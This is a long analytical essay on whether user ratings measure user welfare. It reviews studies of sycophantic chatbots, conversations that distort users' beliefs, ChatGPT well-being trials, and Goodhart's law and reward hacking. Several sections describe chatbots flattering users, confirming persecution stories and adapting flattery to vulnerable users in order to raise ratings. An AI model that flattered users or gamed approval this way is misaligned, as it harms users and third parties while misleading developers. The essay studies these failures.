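An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), includes the chatbot's instructions. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot that treated their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to one that treated them as the opposite. All participants then said how far they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change something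 about themselves, and the researchers averaged these three answers to measure willingness to make amends.

The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the answer | Intention to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
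| Imagined conflict, with varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Affirmation made people approve of the answer more and made them less willing to repair the relationship. Differences in how people use the rating scale are unlikely to explain these results, because random assignment should make bold and cautious raters about equally common in both groups. The effect also appeared in people's messages to the other person, where 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

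A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change people's judgments of fault or their willingness to make amends. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not either, although they rated the same text higher when they believed a human wrote it. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues also report that participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest, so their approval partly reflected a mistake about the kind of advice they were getting.

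The size of the effects is harder to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as affirming, so they compared affirmation only with outright criticism. The difference of 0.49 points in the last experiment could mean that flattery made people less willing to make amends than they were before the conversation, that criticism made them more willing, or both.

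It is also unclear whether the less apologetic participants were worse off. In the imagined conflicts, a large group of outsiders had judged the person to be at fault. But in the last experiment, the researchers asked for conflicts in which it was ambiguous who was right and heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants stated their intentions soon after the conversation, and the researchers did not follow their relationships afterwards.

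Much of the benefit of an apology goes to the person who receives it. Ana's sister may be worse off because of the chatbot's answer, but she cannot rate it. An objective based on users' approval therefore leaves out her welfare, even if Ana's ratings are a perfect guide to Ana's own.

The paper's title mentions dependence, but the researchers measured trust and how likely people thought they were to ask the chatbot similar questions again. Like longer visits to a feed, an intention to return can be a sign of a useful service or of unhealthy reliance.

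### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a different kind of harm in real conversations from Claude.ai. The first two authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and runs the service. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might submit a public comment written by a chatbot that doesn't express their position.

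An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations by their potential to have such effects. The most common of the three severe types was a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user appeared to send unchanged.

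The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three types and across subject areas, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships highly doesn't fully explain it.

When there were signs that harm had already occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still received above-average ratings, but those in which users had acted against their values, or adopted value judgments that were not their own, were rated far below average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. Users who had sent a message the chatbot wrote sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy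 mostly kept believing it, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes.

Ratings therefore seem to detect some harms much better than others. If Ana sends a message that a chatbot wrote and regrets it the same evening, she can give it a thumbs-down, and the developer would learn about the problem. If the chatbot convinces Ben that his neighbours are spying on him, he may be grateful for the warning, and a developer who relied on ratings could mistake the harm for a success.

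These data can't show what caused the ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the classifier makes mistakes. Because the researchers had only single conversations, they could rarely tell whether a user's life got better or worse.

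Whether disempowerment is a loss of welfare also depends on the theory of welfare. Someone who holds an objective list theory that includes knowledge or autonomy would count much of it as a loss. For a hedonist, it depends on how the user feels. Being convinced that his neighbours spy on him would probably make Ben miserable, but other false beliefs are comforting. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself.

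They also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, gives higher scores to answers that disempower people. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from a small number of these, then from larger and larger numbers, so that the reward model's scores had more and more influence on the choice. If the reward model had favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common as the number of answers to choose from increased.

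The share of disempowering answers did not change substantially. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reproduce the preference for disempowering answers found in the raw thumbs ratings, but it did not correct for it either. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which other reward signals had kept flattery under control until the update weakened them. The test is rough because the 360 conversations were not typical of real use and the automated grader sometimes graded almost identical advice differently.

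### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT over 28 days. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what they were told to talk about. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

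*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that neither the chatbot version nor the topic assigned to participants significantly affected these outcomes. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The researchers assigned the version but not the amount of use, so the second result is only a correlation. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, and Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

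Phang and colleagues found that voice users had better emotional well-being than text users who had used the chatbot for the same length of time. But people decide how long to talk after they know which version they have. Suppose Ben finds text dull and stops after five minutes, but would talk for half an hour by voice. He would be a light user if assigned text and a heavy user if assigned voice. Comparing voice and text among heavy users then compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. The comparison by assigned version alone, which showed no significant effect, is more reliable.

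Sharma and colleagues report that two later randomised trials of sustained use published in 2025, one led by Kirk and one by Luettgau, also found no discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or well-being. These results do not establish harm, and the trials may have missed a benefit that only some participants received.

### Where approval and benefit agree

Approval can still be a good guide. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If Ana asks for a recipe without nuts and gets one with almonds, she can see the mistake, and training on her rating will make the chatbot more useful to her. The studies of flattery and disempowerment concentrate on personal advice, where the user often can't check the answer and may have a reason to want a particular one.

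Some users also say chatbots help them with personal problems. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, and both very heavy users of its voice feature and ordinary users said it helped them cope with difficult situations. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports on research into Replika, an app marketed as a friend who always listens. These reports are weaker evidence than a randomized trial with a control group that does not use a chatbot. The people who answered the ChatGPT survey chose to do so, and saying that it helped them is itself a form of approval.

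Short-term relief and long-term dependence can also occur together. A conversation might make Ben less lonely tonight and less likely to call a friend tomorrow. Whether he gains overall depends on how the good evenings compare with the missed calls, and a rating at the end of the conversation can't measure that.

### A rising average and a few large losses

The averages in these studies can hide large differences between people. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content, such as expressions of loneliness or affection, in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most users' conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Signs of dependence were also more common among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth.

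Harm to such a small group does not necessarily reduce average approval. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more flattering, and 1,000 users each rate it once before and once after. The update makes it slightly more pleasant to use for 990 of them. The other ten are in crisis, and the flattery encourages them in a damaging course of action. The developer cannot observe the changes in welfare in the last two columns.

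| Group | Thumbs-up before | Thumbs-up after | Change in welfare per person | Total change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 users | 792 | 842 | +1 | +990 |
| 10 users in crisis | 8 | 10 | −150 | −1,500 |
| All 1,000 users | 800 (80%) | 852 (85.2%) | −0.51 on average | −510 |

Approval rises by more than five percentage points while total welfare falls. In this example the ten users like the new version, as people with distorted beliefs did in Sharma and colleagues' data. Even if all ten recognised the harm and pressed thumbs-down, 842 of the 1,000 ratings would still be positive. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the answer was dull or ruined someone's marriage, so ten people cannot lower the approval rate by more than one percentage point, however badly the new version harms them.

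Whether the update lowers total welfare depends on how gains and losses are compared between people. The total falls only if each person in crisis loses more than 99 times what each of the others gains. If each person in crisis lost 50 instead of 150, the total would rise by 490. Most people would probably agree that a ruined marriage outweighs a great many slightly more pleasant conversations, though it is less obvious how many. Pivato thinks crude comparisons of this kind are enough for many decisions.

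An A/B test is also likely to miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 1,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of including nobody who is harmed. At that rate, the update would seriously harm half a million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

Heavy users can make the problem worse if the developer averages over ratings instead of over people. If Ben talks to the chatbot all day because he can no longer make decisions without it, and rates many of the conversations highly, his ratings raise the chatbot's average more than any other user's, even though he is the user it harms most.

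### Different answers for different users

In the example, everyone got a more flattering chatbot. Training on approval could also produce a chatbot that flatters only the people who respond well to flattery. The operator of the simple feed had to use one weight for both Ana and Ben, but a language model can give them different answers because it bases each answer on what the person has written. A pooled reward model also scores each answer together with the request. Training can therefore make flattery more likely in response to one kind of message without changing the answers to others.

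Suppose the ten users in crisis write in a recognisable way, for example by describing a plot against them. If the chatbot starts to agree with such stories and changes nothing else, thumbs-up ratings rise from 800 to 802. The gain is tiny, but approval doesn't fall in the other 990 conversations, so training that maximises approval will tend to produce this change. Neither the other users nor a tester who tried ordinary requests would notice a difference. Yet total welfare would fall by 1,500, more than under the update that flattered everyone, because no user would benefit.

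Phang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Williams and co-authors as emerging evidence of *social reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its ratings by exploiting social cues, for example by flattering or mirroring users. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information for adapting its answers to each person. OpenAI says that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, although it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

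In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of flattery remained after accounting for personality, demographics and experience with AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be affected. However, as with the Facebook experiments, a few people could account for much of the average effect. Willingness to make amends fell by an average of 0.49 points, which would also happen if a tenth of participants lost nearly five points and the rest were unaffected. Each participant talked to only one version of the chatbot, so the researchers can't calculate the effect on any individual. Detecting differences between groups of people also usually takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

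### What developers measure

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early and comment on them.

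Measuring long-term satisfaction would correct some errors in immediate ratings. If OpenAI asked Ana a month later, she would know how the quarrel with her sister had turned out. But if Ben still believed in the plot against him, he would still be satisfied. People who had stopped using the chatbot because it harmed them might not answer at all. Averaging the later scores also relies on the same assumption of equal slopes as averaging immediate ones.

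A test for sycophancy does not rely on the user's opinion. Cheng and colleagues' measure, for example, is the *action endorsement rate*:

endorsement rate = answers that endorse the user's action / (answers that endorse it + answers that reject it).

Another language model classifies each answer as endorsing or rejecting the user's action. The measure leaves out answers that do neither, because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. A developer also has to decide what the endorsement rate should be, since a chatbot that never endorsed anything would be useless to people who had acted well. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases on general questions, but that figure comes from Reddit users and advice columnists, so it mostly reflects American norms.

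Researchers at both companies have published tools that detect signs of harm in conversations. Phang and colleagues released 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence, and if one of these themes is present, the other 20 check for specific behaviour, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Sharma and colleagues released the instructions for their own classifiers so that other developers could measure disempowerment in the same way. Sharma and colleagues also recommend training that takes account of long-term outcomes, and chatbots that check in with users periodically.

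Developers can use these tools to find and separately count rare cases that an average approval score hides. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users rated, though they could not determine why. Thumbs ratings alone would not have revealed this increase, because users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average.

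But a count of flagged conversations does not show how much each one matters to the person in it. Suppose a developer can reduce the number of users whose delusions the chatbot encourages from ten to two by making it more guarded with everyone who mentions a conflict. Ana then gets a cautious reply when she wants help with her sister, and so do hundreds of others who were in no danger. To decide whether to make the change, the developer still has to compare what Ana and these others lose with what the eight people gain.

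## What the divergences show about the assumed link

Most people who were paid to take a break from Facebook said the break had done them good, and users gave higher ratings to a chatbot that left them less willing to apologise. These results are a problem for a developer who uses minutes or ratings as a proxy for welfare. The developer assumes both that the proxy agrees with each person's own preferences (the consistency condition) and that welfare turns into the proxy by the same rule for everyone (the same-conversion assumption). Evidence can overturn the first assumption much more easily than the second.

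### Inconsistent proxies and unequal conversion

A researcher can show that the minutes Ana spent on the long answer are a poor measure of her welfare by asking whether she would choose that answer again after searching it for one line. This doesn't require studying anyone else.

The test assumes that Ana's later judgment expresses her preferences better than her behaviour did at the time, but few people would object to giving weight to her own calm judgment of her session. Researchers need some assumption of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that the person is trying to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible.

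Unequal conversion is harder to detect, because ratings that understate all of Ben's gains equally still agree with his choices. Suppose the assistant repairs the same spreadsheet for both users, and Ana raises her rating by ten points while Ben raises his by five. The difference shows unequal conversion only if the repair was worth as much to Ben as to Ana.

Experiments that report only averages can't separate the two failures. Suppose an update changes users' approval and their scores on a well-being questionnaire as follows.

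| | Change in approval | Change in well-being score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | +1 |
| Ben | −1 | −10 |
| Average | +4.5 | −4.5 |

Average approval rises and average well-being falls, yet for each user the two move in the same direction. Either Ana's approval responds far more strongly to her welfare than Ben's does to his, or the questionnaire is wrong. To show that a proxy is inconsistent, a researcher needs to measure both approval and well-being for the same person under both versions, but an experiment that assigns each person to one version leaves out that person's measurements under the other.

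Two proxies can also conflict in their comparison of two people, as when Ana's face brightens more than Ben's but he chooses more spontaneously. Even if each proxy agrees perfectly with both users' preferences, the assumption that welfare converts into the proxy by the same rule for both users is false for at least one proxy. The researcher can conclude this without assuming anything about how much either user gains, but would need a further assumption to find out which proxy it is false for.

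### Definition, hypothesis or convention

A developer can protect the stipulation from all such evidence by treating it as a definition, so that "welfare", for the purposes of the assistant, means the approval score. No experiment could then show approval rising while welfare fell, because the two words would name the same quantity. By this definition, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, it would have replaced one objective with another without correcting any mistake about users' welfare.

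But the definition gives nobody a reason to care about the score. Ben wants to know whether the assistant makes his life go better. If the developer tells him that long answers would reduce "welfare", meaning only the score, he can agree and still ask why the score should decide. The developer needs a moral answer, for example that the rule is impartial and anyone can check it. The developer can't reply that high scores are good for people, because that would turn the definition back into a claim that evidence could refute.

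If the link is a hypothesis, "welfare" keeps its ordinary meaning and the developer can be wrong about the link. When Ana rates a flattering answer highly and later wishes she had never read it, the hypothesis has failed for her. To test the hypothesis's comparison of her with Ben, the developer has to add another assumption, such as that equal losses of welfare make people equally likely to leave the service. The developer is then testing the hypothesis and the added assumption together, and can always attribute an unwelcome result to the added assumption.

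List takes a position between these two. He treats the same-conversion assumption as a convention to keep "so long as empirical adequacy permits". For a proxy for changes in welfare, such as the camera, this means the developer should give up the convention only if the consistency condition fails, either because readings clash with people's choices or because two people's readings follow curves of different shapes. If Ben needs twice the gain to produce each reading, the condition still holds and the developer keeps the convention. On List's terms, the convention is therefore open to revision, but not for errors in the comparison between people that the developer adopted it to make.

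A more thorough revision would probably need the kind of justification astronomers had for redefining the second. They had defined it as a fraction of the day, so the Earth's rotation could not, by definition, slow down. They then found that the Moon, the Sun and the inner planets all drifted from their predicted positions in proportion to their speeds. They concluded that the Earth's rotation was irregular, since this explained all the drifts, and changed the definition. A new scale for Ben would similarly have to make something else easier to explain, but Davidson denied that comparisons of welfare between people explain anything.

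Several independent proxies would give the best evidence of whether rating points are equal between people. If estimates from faces, choice speeds and later behaviour all put Ana's gain at 1.5 times Ben's loss, and ratings alone put it at 0.7 times, the developer has a reason to stop treating the points as equal. This falls short of proof, because all the other signs could understate Ben's feelings to the same degree. The developer could still use such evidence to test the convention, provided that they say in advance which findings would count against it. Others can check a commitment such as "We weight all thumbs-up ratings equally unless a fifth of the users who gave them regret it a month later." They can't check a promise to reconsider if good evidence appears, since the developer can dismiss any finding as not good enough.

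### Two policies and a system that can influence the proxy

A researcher can test a proxy, find no fault with it, and see it fail once a system starts to maximise it. Suppose that

proxy reading = change in welfare + influence,

where influence is any rise in the reading that the system can produce without a matching rise in welfare, for example by flattering the user. The system can choose between two policies.

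| Policy | User | Welfare | Influence | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Total | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Ana | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Ben | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Total | 0 | 5 | 5 |

While Policy 1 is in use, the proxy equals welfare for both users, so any test would support the consistency condition and the same-conversion assumption. A system that maximises the proxy total then switches to Policy 2, which raises that total from 4 to 5 but lowers total welfare from 4 to 0. Maximising the lowest proxy reading instead would not reliably prevent the switch, because that reading is 2 under both policies.

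Ben's reading stays at 2 while he loses 5 units of welfare, so his proxy has become inconsistent. We can tell that he is worse off without comparing him with Ana. But Ana gains 1 unit from the switch, so judging Policy 2 worse overall requires weighing her gain against his loss. Policy 2 is worse unless one unit of her welfare matters more than five of his.

The switch also depends on how much influence the system has. If it could raise Ben's reading by only 3, Policy 2 would total 3 and the system would keep Policy 1. A more capable system would do more harm with the same proxy. An error that is the same under every policy doesn't change the system's choice. If Ben's reading were 5 points too high under both policies, the totals would be 9 and 5, and the system would still choose Policy 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about any constant added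 to a reward.

List's observer only records what people's faces show, whereas an AI system trained on those faces has an incentive to change them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) accounts for this in its definition of *reward hacking*, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A system hacks the proxy if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a policy optimised for average speed does worse on the true reward than typical human driving. A developer who has verified a proxy under one version of an assistant therefore has to verify it again under the next.

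### Goodhart's law and reward over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart described a problem of this kind in monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law*, as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997, is that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. The law remained a saying for decades, but researchers have recently studied when it holds and how much damage follows.

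One explanation is that the objective leaves out some of what its designers care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table traces one possible path, assuming that diversity and well-being can't fall below zero.

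| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system trades diversity, which the designers have plenty of, for revenue, which they lack, and everyone would call the proxy a success. Later, the same trade destroys more value than it creates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also prove that overall value eventually falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

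The attributes could also be the welfare of different people. Anyone whose welfare the objective omits, and who competes with the others for limited resources, would then end up as badly off as the constraints allow. Ana's sister is in this position, because Ana's chatbot conversations affect her but she never rates them. The result holds without any exchange rate between people's welfare.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimised language models against the proxies. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the gold score followed

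gold score = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain has vanished. Larger proxy models and more data led to better results.

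The gold model gives each answer one score for everybody, so these experiments show only how far a proxy can diverge from the score it approximates. Even a perfect copy of the gold model would include whatever comparison between people that score contained.

Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Noise of this kind can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, for example, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy, so the proxy only overstates the improvement. The fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from some other problem.

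Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In terms of welfare W and influence I, their result for bell curves is that, at high readings, expected welfare is roughly the reading multiplied by

[Var(W) + Cov(W, I)] / [Var(W) + Var(I) + 2 Cov(W, I)].

They apply the fraction where welfare varies more than influence, which guarantees that it is positive. It can be negative where influence varies more. With variances of 1 for welfare and 4 for influence and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so each extra point on the proxy is associated with 0.25 units less welfare. The two-policy example has the same structure, because influence is greatest where Ben's welfare is lowest.

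The link between a proxy and its goal also depends on how common extreme values are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy readings. An answer can do Ben only a limited amount of good, so if flattery can raise his rating almost without limit, the answers he rates highest will mostly be flattering.

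True reward does not always fall when a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, the proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers while the true reward stayed near zero. Training made the proxy useless as a sign of better answers without making the answers worse.

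More feedback helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by about a fifth. Allowing more divergence without collecting more data cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted the experiments closely, although they again used another reward model in place of people.

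*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and a system with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. The theorem concerns an ideal optimiser, so it does not predict what any existing chatbot will do. But it suggests that a developer should state both what a proxy measures and how strongly a system can safely optimise it.

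Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy repeatedly. At each step, the designers include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to improve them, and let the system improve those a little before choosing again. This guarantees progress only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the designers' reactions and doesn't waste the resources it takes from the omitted attributes. The designers also have to know which attributes matter most, and if the attributes represent people, knowing this requires comparing their welfare.

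### When the system changes what people want

A system can influence a person's preferences as well as their ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. His first exposure counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later exposure at +100. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will always convert him.

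Asking Bob afterwards would not expose the problem, since his considered preferences now agree with the proxy. The developer could rely on his original preferences instead. But under that rule, the system would keep supplying conspiracy content to someone who already believed in conspiracies when he started using it, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. The developer can't identify the right rule from the numbers alone. If the content were a demanding course that Bob dreads and later values, the numbers would be the same, but the change would be welcome.

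The consistency condition therefore also depends on a moral judgment once a system can change people. To say whether the proxy agrees with Bob's preferences, the developer has to choose between his earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that this resembles combining the preferences of different people, but is harder because the system can affect which preferences people will have.

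### Adaptive preferences

Hardship can change people's preferences even when no AI influences them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately trying to be content with what is available. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on pleasure or desire can make their disadvantage look slight. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor Indian village who lacked a reliable supply of clean water but had not thought of their situation as unjust until a government programme encouraged them to.

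Suppose Ben writes to the assistant in a language it handles badly. He has never seen better answers and rates the ones he gets at 70. Ana gets much better answers in English and also rates them at 70. Under the same-conversion assumption, they are equally well off, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off has no reason to put scarce training effort into Ben's language. A forecast of his ratings could also understate what he would gain from an improvement, because he doesn't miss better answers he has never seen.

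Whether the proxy has misled the developer depends on why Ben gave a rating of 70. If he is frustrated and uses 70 to mean "as good as I can expect", he converts welfare into ratings by a different rule from Ana's, and the same-conversion assumption is false on almost any theory of welfare. If he is as content as she is, a hedonist would say that the ratings are correct, while an objective list theorist who counts knowledge as part of welfare would say that Ben is worse off because he learns less. List's argument covers only welfare as a mental state, so a contented Ben is not a counterexample to it.

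The developer could let Ben use a much better version for a month and then ask him to rate the old one again. If he now gives it 30, his earlier answer probably reflected low expectations. But he may also have become harder to please, so the developer again has to decide which of his judgments to trust.

Correcting such ratings from outside is risky too. Many people with disabilities say that their lives go well, and an official who discounted their answers as adaptive might be replacing their knowledge with a prejudice. The case for a correction is stronger when people revise their own answers after gaining access to something better. In Ben's case, the developer can also compare how often the assistant answers correctly in the two languages. That comparison gives the developer a reason to question two equal ratings, though it doesn't measure Ben's welfare.

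### Who may choose the rule

Almost none of the people a stipulation affects have agreed to it. Ben didn't decide that his rating points should count the same as Ana's, and Ana's sister doesn't even use the chatbot.

Developers have a practical claim to decide. An assistant needs some objective before its first user arrives, and its developer has the data to notice when approval and other signs of benefit diverge. That knowledge matters if the stipulation is a hypothesis. But developers also earn money when people return, so they have an interest in concluding that frequent use is good for users. And if the stipulation is a definition, whether it treats Ben fairly is a moral question, which expertise about data doesn't equip the developer to answer any better than Ben can.

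Users have the strongest claim to judge what is good for themselves. Ana is better placed than anyone else to say that her minutes misrepresent her. Users' claim to decide how they are compared with each other is weaker, because each of them has a stake in the result. Suppose 60 users rate boldly and 40 cautiously, and they vote on whether to correct for differences in scale use. The bold majority can vote to keep the uncorrected ratings, which give them more influence. People who have adapted to poor service may not ask for a better rule, and people like Ana's sister have no vote.

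Public bodies can represent people who never use a system, and citizens can remove those who run them. The British Treasury assumes in its guidance that a point of life satisfaction is worth the same to everybody, but it has published this assumption, so a member of parliament can challenge it. But an official rule could impose one theory of welfare on people who reject it, and a rule that suits the appraisal of public spending might work badly for a companion chatbot.

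Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standards for an AI system should fit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. This answers the complaint that one party imposes the rule on the rest, though someone still has to decide who has a stake and what happens if they can't agree. The work could also be divided, with independent researchers checking whether a proxy agrees with people's considered preferences and representatives of users and non-users debating how to compare one person's welfare with another's.

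A regulator could support this without choosing the rule. It could require developers to publish the proxy they maximise, the formula that combines people's readings, and the findings that would lead them to abandon it. Ben could then learn that the assistant counts his five-point rise half as much as Ana's ten-point rise, and object before the developer chooses a default.

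## Comparing people without a welfare proxy

Suppose Ben does object, and the developer accepts that none of the available proxies treats him and Ana alike. The assistant still needs a default style. The developer can compare the two users on some other basis, which requires a different stipulation, or look for a way to decide without comparing them.

### States with the same value for everyone

List describes a second way to settle comparisons, which uses anchor states and needs no proxy. The developer picks one or two situations and stipulates that each has the same value for everyone. List's examples are a "deprivation" and a "saturation" bundle of goods. Each person's choices then show where everything else lies relative to the anchors.

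| Stipulation | Evidence about preferences | Comparisons it settles |
|---|---|---|
| One state has a welfare of zero for everyone | Simple rankings | Zero-line |
| Going from one state to another is an equal gain for everyone | Choices among lotteries | Unit |
| Each of two states has the same welfare for everyone | Choices among lotteries | Level and unit |

For the assistant, the anchors could be getting no answer, at 0, and getting an ideal answer, at 1. Suppose lottery choices then put Ana at 0.8 for brief answers and 0.5 for long ones, and Ben at 0.4 for brief answers and 0.6 for long ones, as on the developer's original scales. Brief answers have the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. The colleague can no longer double Ben's numbers, because an ideal answer would then be worth 2 to Ben and 1 to Ana.

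Health economists use anchor states in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. A year in any other condition usually falls in between, or below 0 if it is worse than being dead. One way to find the value is to ask a patient to choose between living with the condition and a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same chronic pain. If Ana would accept at most a 10% risk of death and Ben at most 30%, the condition has a value of 0.9 for her and 0.7 for him. A cure would add 0.1 QALYs a year for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, so a hospital that could cure only one of them would choose Ben, if both have equally long to live.

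This conclusion depends on stipulating that the gap between death and full health is as large for Ana as for Ben. She may refuse the greater risk because she has more to live for. If the gap is more than three times as large for her, she gains more from the cure than he does, but we could not learn this from either person's choices between treatments. People usually defend the stipulation on moral grounds, arguing that a year of healthy life should count the same whoever lives it. Health economists often average many people's answers and apply one value per condition to every patient, which leaves the difference between Ana and Ben out of the calculation.

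The assistant's anchors are harder to defend in this way. Ben may need the assistant for his job while Ana uses it to settle pub arguments, so going from no answer to an ideal one would matter more to him. List allows for such cases by letting the anchor states differ between people, so the developer could match Ben's ideal answer with some larger benefit for Ana. But to pick that benefit, the developer would already have to judge how much each of them gains.

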